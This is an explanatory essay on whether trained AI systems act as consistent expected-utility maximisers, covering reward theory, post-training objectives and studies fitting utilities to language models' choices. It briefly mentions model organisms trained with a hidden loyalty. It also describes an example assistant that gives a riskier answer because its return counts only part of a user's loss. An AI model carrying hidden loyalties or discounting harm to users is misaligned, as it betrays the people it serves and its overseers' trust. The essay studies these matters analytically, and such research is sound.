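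In reinforcement learning, the reward supplies a standard from outside the agent, and the training algorithm does not use the agent's own preferences. If a training episode offers a cycle of trades and the reward falls with every penny spent, a policy that goes round the cycle gets a lower return, and training will tend to change it. This can happen without the agent noticing the problem or wanting to fix it, so most of Grace's conditions are not needed.

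The same fact limits what training can do. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Evolution pushes towards rationality, he says, "but only in the situations that actually occur." He expected self-improving systems to be different, because they would look ahead for vulnerabilities and remove them. But a system can do this only if it meets all four of Grace's conditions.

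Ordinary training is closer to the bird's case. It directly removes only the losses that come up in training and are penalised. If no episode offers the third swap in a cycle, or if the reward ignores the pennies lost, the cycle goes unpenalised and no update targets it, though it may disappear as a side effect of learning something else. Even penalising a cycle may leave the underlying preferences intact, because the network can learn to refuse the last trade in that one setting. And an agent that never accepts anything worse than what it has already turned down does not incur such losses, so penalising them does not push it to close its preferential gaps.

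## What reward-based training selects for

A second argument for expecting consistent agents does not rely on traders or money pumps. Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its expected return, so a policy that is optimal in training already maximises the expected value of some quantity.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set out the standard formula. At each step t the agent is in a state s, a description of its situation, and takes an action a. The training set-up pays a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a whole episode ξ is

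G(ξ) = Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)

and the score of a policy π is its average return over the episodes it produces:

J(π) = E[G(ξ)]

In a given environment, a policy determines the probability of every possible episode, so it defines a lottery over episodes. J is the expected utility of that lottery, with the return G as the utility function. Any ranking by expected utility satisfies all four conditions of the expected utility theorem, so the ranking of policies by J does too. But this ranking belongs to the training set-up, and the trained policy's own preferences may differ from it.

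The argument assumes that the policy is optimal, which training seldom guarantees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on suboptimal policies without any sign of it. A policy that collects 95% of the available return may lose the other 5% through the kind of inconsistency that the argument was meant to rule out.

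Training constrains even an optimal policy only in the states the agent reaches during training. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Every reward function gives them the same score, so the formula for J doesn't determine what the agent would do there, or in any other situation outside the training tasks. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. So an agent could be optimal for some reward function in each environment, but not for the same one in all of them.

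Any policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. The claim that a trained agent maximises expected return is therefore informative only if we specify the reward and the tasks.

### Expected return and attitudes to money

An agent that maximises expected return can make risk-averse, risk-seeking or risk-neutral choices about money, depending on how its reward is defined. Suppose the reward is 1 if the agent finishes an episode with at least $50 and 0 otherwise. A certain $50 has an expected return of 1, while a 50% chance of $200 has an expected return of 0.5, so the best policy takes the $50 although the gamble averages $100. If the threshold is $200 instead, the best policy takes the gamble even over a certain $150. If the reward equals the final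 balance in dollars, the best policy is risk-neutral about money.

Developers can therefore try to choose an AI system's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, whatever their final goals turn out to be.

Caution about the return itself is harder to train. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 reward to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The usual way to model this preference is to apply a concave function to the return. But standard rewards are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action (or the latest experience). Skalse and Abate report that no Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies that this concave function produces.

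*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying a concave function to each step's reward, the obvious workaround, from applying it to the whole return. For example, two rewards of 50 have the same total as a reward of 100 followed by nothing, so the square root of the total is 10 in both cases. Adding the square roots of the separate rewards instead gives about 14 for the first and 10 for the second. An agent trained on the step-by-step version would therefore prefer steady rewards even where there is no risk. Including a running total in the state solves this problem, because the final reward can then be any function of that total, as in the example with the $50 threshold.

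### Which preferences a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that someone's preferences must meet for this to be true.

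Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, every history has a utility, and the reward at each step can be defined as the change in utility. But calculating that reward may require a memory of the whole history so far. A Markov reward, which doesn't need that memory, requires a fifth condition that they call temporal γ-indifference.

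Let t be one step of experience, and let A and B be two lotteries over what comes after it. Write t·A for "t, then A". The condition requires that putting t in front multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every A and B. We can state this without mentioning strength. The agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

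- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

If γ(t) is 1, this means that when two futures are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has the extra step in front. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that the utility of any history h with t in front is

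u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

A strong dislike of variance violates the fifth condition. In one of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that its total is always 1. The outcome of the first step has reversed its preference about the second, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do. Its preferences may still satisfy the other four conditions, as they do if it has a concave utility function over its total reward.

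*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the reward hypothesis is true, a reward can encode only goals that satisfy completeness, meaning goals with no incomparable options. A developer could not write a reward that leaves a preferential gap between the egg and the album, since equal rewards would express indifference. This doesn't show that the trained agent has no preferential gaps, because training may never make it choose between the egg and the album.

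Abel and colleagues approached the question from behaviour. They let a task be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and proved that for each type there are tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward captures. (In a recent review, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for acceptable policies as though it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because an environment with only one possible policy gives the reward nothing to get wrong.)

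One of the paper's examples has two states with the same two actions available in each, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the agent did elsewhere. Taking the same action in both states is then also optimal, which the task forbids. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Both tasks become expressible if the state records what the agent did before, so the limit depends on how the developer defines the state.

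Abel and colleagues tested how often Markov rewards fail to express a task by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment if one exists.

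Skalse and Abate later showed that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the desired trade-off between them is a fixed weighted sum. With a few degenerate exceptions, this excludes giving one reward strict priority, maximising the lowest reward, maximising the number of rewards that pass a threshold, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another. They require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They defend this demanding standard on the ground that training in complex environments usually ends with a suboptimal policy, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters.

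Some of these objectives fail because they violate the expected utility conditions themselves. Bowling and colleagues show this for constraints. Suppose a delivery robot must maximise parcels delivered without draining its battery on average. Route A delivers one parcel and leaves the battery level unchanged. Route B delivers two but drains one unit, which breaks the constraint, so the robot should prefer A. Now suppose each route is replaced by a lottery with a 50% chance of taking that route and a 50% chance of charging for an hour, which delivers nothing and adds one unit. The lottery with A delivers half a parcel on average. The lottery with B delivers one and just meets the constraint, so the robot should now prefer it. This reversal violates independence, which requires the preference to stay the same when both routes are mixed equally with the same third option.

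Strict priorities violate continuity instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that a list of rewards can represent preferences without continuity if they meet the other three conditions and past events don't affect preferences about the future. The agent compares expected returns on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. An agent that will not accept any extra chance of a catastrophe, whatever it gains elsewhere, needs at least two rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) interprets the work of Skalse and Abate as a reason not to assume that one reward has captured every relevant trade-off, though not as showing that single rewards are always inadequate.

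### Predicting text and the penalty for drift

Language models are first trained on a different objective. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This average is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". A model that assigns 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61, while a model that assigns 90% and 10% scores about −0.76.

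The next-token prediction objective is also an expected score, but it ranks predictions, not states of the world. The training texts are already written, so the model's outputs can't change which token comes next in them. A model that answers "tea" 70% of the time has learned how people write about drinks, but it was not rewarded for bringing about more tea. It can acquire preferences about the world only indirectly, by imitating writers who have them, and those writers may be inconsistent or disagree with one another.

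Post-training does reward the model's own outputs, but a common version also penalises it for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, explain the usual reason: developers collect human judgements in advance, and a model that moves too far from its starting point may overfit to them. If we treat a whole response a as one action, the objective is to maximise

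Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here r(a) is the reward for the response, π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

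where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β · log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Only π = π* makes that divergence zero.

The optimal policy is therefore random. Suppose a good response has reward 1 and reference probability 0.2, and a bad one has reward 0 and reference probability 0.8. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 this rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

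An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to all its components, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed the largest. In the example with β = 1, always giving the good response scores −0.61 on the penalised objective, and always giving the bad one scores −0.22. The 40–60 mixture scores higher than both, at 0.30, so no utility function over the two responses could rank the options this way. We could call the whole objective an expected reward, but the "reward" for a response would then depend on how likely the policy was to give it.

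Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile this kind of randomness with expected utility. He studies a closely related objective that adds a bonus for spreading probability across actions, and he agrees that the bonus violates independence if the condition covers all chances, including the agent's own randomising. He therefore applies independence only to chances that the environment imposes and treats the agent's randomising separately. The bonus then measures how much the agent values being able to choose an action rather than having it imposed. With some further conditions, including one that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it, he derives the exponential formula. Pitis grants that his conditions assume the value of choosing and don't explain it. They show that such an agent can be orderly, but it isn't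 an expected utility maximiser in the sense used here.

The formula also affects what we can infer from a model's choices. Its log-odds of giving response a over response b are

(r(a) − r(b)) / β + log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))

so they combine the difference in reward with the reference model's habits. In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the bad response 60% of the time. Anyone who took the more frequent response to be the preferred one would get the rewards backwards. Wording matters as well. Pitis imagines eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. If the reference model gives all eleven the same probability, the shared message gets about 91% of the total and the distinct response gets 9%.

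The reward may come from people's comparisons of responses, and then the ordinalists' problem returns, because comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave the trained model far from the best one available. In one of their examples, a model cannot tell three questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. With numbers that fit their description, strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A, but it is never the best on any question. Standard training on comparisons, which they treat as a form of voting by rank, selects A. C loses to A by only 0.1 on the first two questions and beats it by 0.5 on the third, but the comparisons don't record these margins.

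### Risk attitudes that nobody specified

An agent's attitude to risk can come from how it learns as well as from its reward. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a simple algorithm called ε-greedy, which records the average reward from each action, usually picks the action with the highest average, and occasionally picks at random. In one case, the algorithm chooses between a safe action that always gives 0 and a risky one that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Since the expected rewards are equal, a risk-neutral learner should end up choosing both actions equally often. Haupt and Narayanan prove that if the algorithm explores less and less over time, but never stops exploring, the probability that it chooses the safe action approaches 1.

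The cause is a bias in the data the algorithm collects. After a lucky run on the risky lever, it keeps pulling that lever, and further payoffs soon correct its overly high estimate. After an unlucky run, it mostly stops pulling the lever, so the low estimate remains. The algorithm can therefore avoid the risky lever for a while even when that lever pays more on average. It becomes risk-neutral again if it gives more weight to payoffs from actions it was unlikely to take, or if it adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it has seldom tried.

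The proof covers a basic algorithm with a completely safe option, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a deep network. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a little evidence from five neural-network agents, each trained with a different risk setting on choices between a certain payoff and a risky one. The agents' attitudes to risk mostly followed their settings, but the one meant to be risk-neutral was slightly risk-averse.

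Limited resources can change an agent's behaviour even if it learns perfectly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that maximise expected total reward but must stop when their budget runs out. Stopping forfeits all future reward, which encourages caution. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 can take a certain gain of 1, or an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 12. The gamble gains 1.5 on average, but losing it would force the agent to stop. If the agent expects another 50 from later rounds, that 50% chance of stopping reduces its expected future reward by 25, so it does better to take the 1.

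The same rule can encourage recklessness, because an agent cannot lose more than it has. In another example from the same paper, an AI assistant earns 10 for a satisfied user and loses 20 for a dissatisfied one or 100 for a very dissatisfied one. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, however, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The averages become 8 and 9, so it gives the extremely detailed answer. It still maximises expected return exactly, but its return counts only 10 of the 100 that the user loses.

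## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

Arguments about traders and rewards can suggest what training ought to produce, but they don't establish how consistent any existing model is. Researchers can test this by asking a model to make thousands of choices and checking whether one utility function accounts for them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*, and several later studies reuse their method. *Utility Engineering* concludes that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models become more capable. Here, "coherent" means that preferences are complete and transitive. Consistency also requires continuity and independence, so the researchers separately tested whether the models value lotteries at their expected utility.

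### From answers to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". It answered each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. The researchers treated the share of the twenty answers that favoured an outcome as the probability that the model chooses it. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

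The twenty answers often disagree. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it predicts the same choice every time unless the two outcomes are exactly equal. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). For each answer, the language model behaves as though it drew a fresh utility for both outcomes and picked the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

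P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose a holiday has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, and a dinner has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 1, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is also 1, so the model chooses the holiday with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. That is about 17 answers in 20. Doubling both standard deviations would lower the figure to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

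The formula gives x more than a 50% chance exactly when x has the higher mean. Its predictions therefore cover every pair and never form a cycle, whatever the language model answers. The Thurstonian model assumes completeness and transitivity, and the evidence for them is how closely its predictions match the answers.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes would take a lot of compute, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, roughly 7%, to estimate 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome). They began with random pairs and fitted the utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close estimated means and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the Thurstonian method to 144 scenarios, few enough to ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

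### How good the fit is

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. They write correlations as percentages, so −100% would mean that a quantity falls in a straight line as MMLU scores rise. The numbers changed somewhat between the paper's first version, from February 2025, and the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

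| Correlation with MMLU score | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utilities | −76.7% (loss) | 75.6% (accuracy) |
| Average confidence of choices | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −78.7% | −78.7% |
| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | −90.9% | −87.4% |
| Error on lotteries with implied probabilities | −76.8% | −67.6% |

To measure cycles, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how often a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Both versions report that this rate falls below 1% in the largest models. The NeurIPS version also gives a figure for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models tested, that works out at about 2.5%. This is higher but still low compared with about 33% for a baseline that answers at random.

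The loss in the first version is cross-entropy, which is higher when the fitted utilities give a low probability to the model's actual answers. The loss depends on how decisive the model is as well as how consistent it is. If a model picks x 60% of the time, a perfect prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.67. If it picks x 95% of the time, a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.20. So the loss would fall with capability if stronger models merely gave the same answer more often.

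The NeurIPS version avoids part of this problem by reporting how often the fitted utilities predict a model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting. The figure is 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the random baseline. However, random pairs from a list that includes both coffee mugs and asteroid impacts are often easy to predict. Suppose a model has a perfect ranking of the outcomes, and the fit only places each outcome in the correct fifth of that ranking. The fit would correctly predict the 80% of pairs that fall in different fifths and, by guessing, half of the rest, or 90% in total. GPT-4o's answers clearly have an order, but 92% accuracy is compatible with a fairly coarse one.

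Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence, because completeness permits indifference. Rising confidence shows that models become more decisive, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive choices could still be arranged at random.

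### Two scales of utility

Even a perfect fit on sure outcomes would establish only a ranking. The first version of the paper said that completeness and transitivity determine a utility function up to its scale and zero point. The NeurIPS version corrects this and says that any transformation that preserves the order would fit equally well, which is what the ordinalists held about choices without risk. But the Thurstonian fit also produces definite distances between outcomes, based on how noisy the choices are.

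Suppose a model picks a dinner over getting nothing in 84% of its answers, a holiday over the dinner in 84%, and the holiday over getting nothing in 98%. If all three outcomes are equally noisy, the dinner's mean utility is exactly halfway between the other two. But if the noise can differ, the same percentages also fit a mean of 0 for getting nothing, 0.6 for the dinner and 1 for the holiday, with variances of 0.225, 0.135 and 0.025 respectively. Comparisons among 500 outcomes allow far fewer such alternatives, but the distances between means still depend on assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across outcomes.

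Von Neumann and Morgenstern define utilities by an agent's preferences between lotteries, so the utilities don't depend on noise in its choices. An agent that never answered at random would still have them, but a Thurstonian model fitted to its choices among sure outcomes could recover only the order of the utilities. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates utilities from noisy choices between lotteries and treats the size of the noise as a separate unknown.

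*Utility Engineering* tests whether the utility of a lottery matches the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The researchers added lotteries to the list of options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and used the model's choices to fit a utility for each one. Other lotteries didn't state the probabilities, so the model had to estimate them. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the weighted average over individual candidates.

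A model could easily fail this test even if it ranked sure outcomes perfectly. For example, it could value every lottery at its worst outcome or ignore the stated probabilities. The strong correlations with MMLU score are therefore the paper's best evidence that expected utility describes more capable models' choices more accurately.

A correlation doesn't show how large the remaining error is. In the NeurIPS version's plots, the average error for stated probabilities falls from roughly 1.0 in the weakest models to 0.3 in the strongest, and for implied probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.2. In the first version's plots, it falls from about 1.2 to 0.4 for stated probabilities and from about 0.8 to 0.2 for implied ones. The fitted utilities range from about −3 to 3. In the example of the holiday and the dinner, where the combined standard deviation was 1, an error of 0.3 would turn an even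 choice into a 62–38 one, and an error of 1.0 into an 84–16 one. The same error matters more in a model whose choices are less noisy. So expected utility is a fair approximation for the strongest of these models and a poor one for the weakest.

An error on this test also has more than one possible cause. Suppose an agent satisfies all four conditions and finds the dinner as good as a 60% chance of the holiday, but noise in its choices leads the fit to place the dinner's utility halfway between those of the holiday and nothing. The agent prefers the dinner to a coin toss between the holiday and nothing, while the fitted utilities imply that the two are equally good. The test records an error even though the agent is an expected utility maximiser. For implied lotteries, a disagreement about how likely each candidate is to win would also count as an error. Direct tests of independence or continuity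 can separate these causes.

An agent can also score well on some lotteries while ignoring the probabilities. When two outcomes have a 50% chance each, it could take a plain average of their utilities and still pass, so lotteries with unequal probabilities are more informative.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a related test on 20 small stories. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then is either promoted or burns out. His chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. They checked whether a model's utility for each starting point matched the average utility of the endings, weighted by their probabilities. The mismatch shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −66.0% in the first version of the paper and −55.6% in the NeurIPS version. The match was much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, as we would expect if the utilities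 reflect ordinary beliefs about what hard work leads to.

### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities in the networks' internal activations. They trained linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility as the model read the outcome's description. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion, their accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

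The larger model's activations therefore contain enough information to recover much of its ranking, but this doesn't establish that the model uses that information when it chooses. A probe could find the same information in a network that had only learned how good most writers would consider each outcome. The paper's finding that the utilities of capable models grow more alike is compatible with this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence comes largely from overlapping pretraining data.

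The fitted utilities also depend on which character the model is playing. When the researchers told a model to answer as various politicians, the correlation between its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while that between Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. A short instruction can produce a different utility function, so the published utilities describe each model's default character.

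### Indifference, gaps and position bias

A model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot express indifference or say that it can't compare the options. When the choice is close, models often pick the same letter in both orders. In an example from the NeurIPS version, GPT-4o picks A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it takes the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it takes the car. In a sample of close pairs, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B.

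If a model always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives a 50% preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct because models use a fixed letter to signal indifference. Their evidence is that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices on pairs left out of the fitting. But averaging would help whatever caused the bias, because it cancels any constant pull towards one letter. The improvement therefore shows that the answers contain an ordering once the bias is removed, but it doesn't show that the bias expresses indifference.

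The car example is also compatible with a preferential gap. GPT-4o would have a gap if it still picked A in both orders at $3,100, and again at $4,000, but the three published sums are too far apart to show whether it would. The Thurstonian fit doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference either, because it represents both as two outcomes with nearly equal means. The distinction matters for the dispute over completeness because Thornley thinks capable agents might keep preferential gaps.

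Later studies differ in how they handle unusable answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the utility fitting on sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, counts a reply that is neither A nor B as half a vote for each, so refusing to choose looks like indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how likely the model is to give one of the offered answers, and separately whether it favours one label when both stand for the same option. These measures reveal refusals and label bias, but they can't detect a gap in the model's preferences if it picks a letter anyway.

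Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that a rule forbidding something regardless of the benefit violates continuity and would require infinite utilities.

### What the question means to the model

The paper's most widely discussed claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, the researchers fitted utilities to outcomes in which N people from a given country are saved from terminal illness, and then fitted a curve for each country:

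U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two countries' curves give equal utility. Because the curves are logarithmic, a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. If a is 0.2 for both countries, a difference of 0.46 in b, on a scale from −3 to 3, produces a tenfold exchange rate. Extrapolation can produce even stranger figures. In the first version's chart of how GPT-4o values the wellbeing of particular individuals, one exchange rate is 6.4 × 10²¹, although the fitted curves cover only about a tenth of a year to ten years of healthy life.

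Olli Järviniemi, one of the paper's early readers, pointed out several predictions one could draw from the claim about Japanese lives. GPT-4o might recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, value Japanese lives ten times as highly when comparing charities, or, if it ran a company, accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could test each prediction by putting the model in such a situation. Järviniemi thought answers to A-or-B questions about states of the world provided very little evidence for any of these predictions.

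Part of the difficulty is that the question is about observations, so a model could interpret it as "Which piece of news would you rather hear?" A person might reasonably be less pleased by news that reveals something bad about the world. For example, news that a patient has recovered from a rare disease may also reveal that the disease has reached their country. Being less pleased by this news doesn't show how much the person values anyone's life. The paper's first author replied that the team had intended the model to compare the states of the world implied by each observation, relative to an assumed baseline. The NeurIPS version lists the baseline as a limitation because models may assume different ones. If a model assumes that cancer has already been cured, it would assign little value to the observation that it has.

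Another reader reran the released code with more explicit options, each stating that the other group would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The first author replied that the new wording described different states of the world, so he would expect different utilities. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function. He said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

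The paper's own checks gave more favourable results, but they tested changes that leave the meaning of the questions alone. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated highly across all these versions. So the broad ordering seems to survive such changes, while the exchange rates can shift a good deal when the wording makes the consequences clearer. A utility function fitted under one wording is a reasonable guide to how the model answers that kind of question, but it is a poor basis for calculating how many lives the model would trade.

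### Choices over time

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums paid one month to five years later. They used the answers to estimate a discount curve, which gives the present value of a dollar at each delay. GPT-4o's curve closely followed a hyperbola, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, rather than an exponential, in which each extra month reduces value by the same proportion.

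Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent reverse its choices as time passes. Suppose an agent values a dollar t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) dollars now. Then $1,500 in a year is worth about $682 to it, so it prefers $1,000 today. If both payments are five years further off, the $1,000 is worth about $143 and the $1,500 about $183, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the five years are up, it will want to switch to the smaller sum, and a trader could charge it for the switch.

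The researchers didn't ask the models to make the second choice after a delay, so the reversal is an inference. The inference is natural because a language model that answers each new conversation from the same fixed weights would apply the same curve at every date. The reversal doesn't violate the four conditions at any single moment, because a utility function can assign any value to each dated payment. But no single utility function fits the agent's choices both before and after the delay. The preferences also violate the extra condition that Bowling and colleagues require for a Markov reward, because adding the same wait before both options reverses the preference between them.

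The paper reports that hyperbolic discounting describes models more accurately as they become more capable, and it interprets such discounting as a sign that models give considerable weight to the distant future. The correlation between MMLU score and the error of the hyperbolic fit is −56.3% in the first version and −57.6% in the NeurIPS version. The claim that exponential curves become less accurate has weaker support in the NeurIPS version, where the corresponding correlation drops from 70.6% to 9.3%.

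### Replications and measures of decisiveness

The models in *Utility Engineering* were mostly from 2024 or earlier. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.4, and required each model to carry out the task it chose. Because many of these models score near the top of MMLU, the study used a broader index of capability. When the models chose between questions from Quora, more capable models had a lower probability of a cycle (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences (correlation 0.51).

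The result depends partly on position bias. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong bias (at least a 76% chance of picking one position when the options were otherwise equal). The correlation weakened only to −0.60 on the Quora questions. It was −0.25, not statistically distinguishable from zero, on a second set of choices between professional tasks from 44 occupations.

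Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because choices that depend on position are inconsistent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues instead treat position bias as indifference and average it out. The stricter treatment seems better for predicting whether someone could exploit a model, since a trader can choose the order in which to present the offers, but averaging makes more sense for finding out whether the model has an underlying ranking. On the professional tasks, however, much of the apparent gain in transitivity may just be a decline in position bias.

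An overall measure of fit can also hide local mistakes. The reader who reran the released code found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, probably because the method never compares most pairs directly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests for such reversals with ladders of outcomes that differ only in degree. Each outcome should do at least as well against a given alternative as the outcome one step below it. This test is more demanding than predicting most choices correctly, and a failure is easier to interpret, because few agents have a reason to prefer the smaller of two otherwise identical benefits.

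A simpler summary measure comes from the research group Arcadia Alignment. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), Tan and colleagues score a model's "μ-decisiveness" from 0 to 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reuses their code and their 500 items, describes the calculation. It fits a Thurstonian model in which every item has a variance of 1, uses the fitted means to predict the choice for all 124,750 pairs, and averages how far the predictions are from 50%. On a scale that gives a certain choice 1, the contribution of each pair is

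|2 · Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2 ) − 1|

If the means differ by 1, the predicted split is 76–24 and the pair contributes 0.52. Confident choices that form cycles pull the fitted means together, which lowers the score. Steady indifference also lowers it, even though it violates none of the four conditions. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ordering, but a low one could result from either inconsistency or a lack of strong preferences.

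Tan and colleagues found that decisiveness rises with capability within model families, but the relationship is uneven among the most capable models from different families. They also tested "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, such as a hidden loyalty, so that researchers can study it. Almost all of these were much less decisive than the models they came from, even though most still did well on MMLU. Models with similar knowledge can thus differ greatly in decisiveness, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the trend across ordinary models. Some of the drop may have occurred because the fine-tuned models also became worse at following instructions. A model that answers A-or-B questions carelessly will look indecisive whatever it prefers.

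## Testing language models against the axioms

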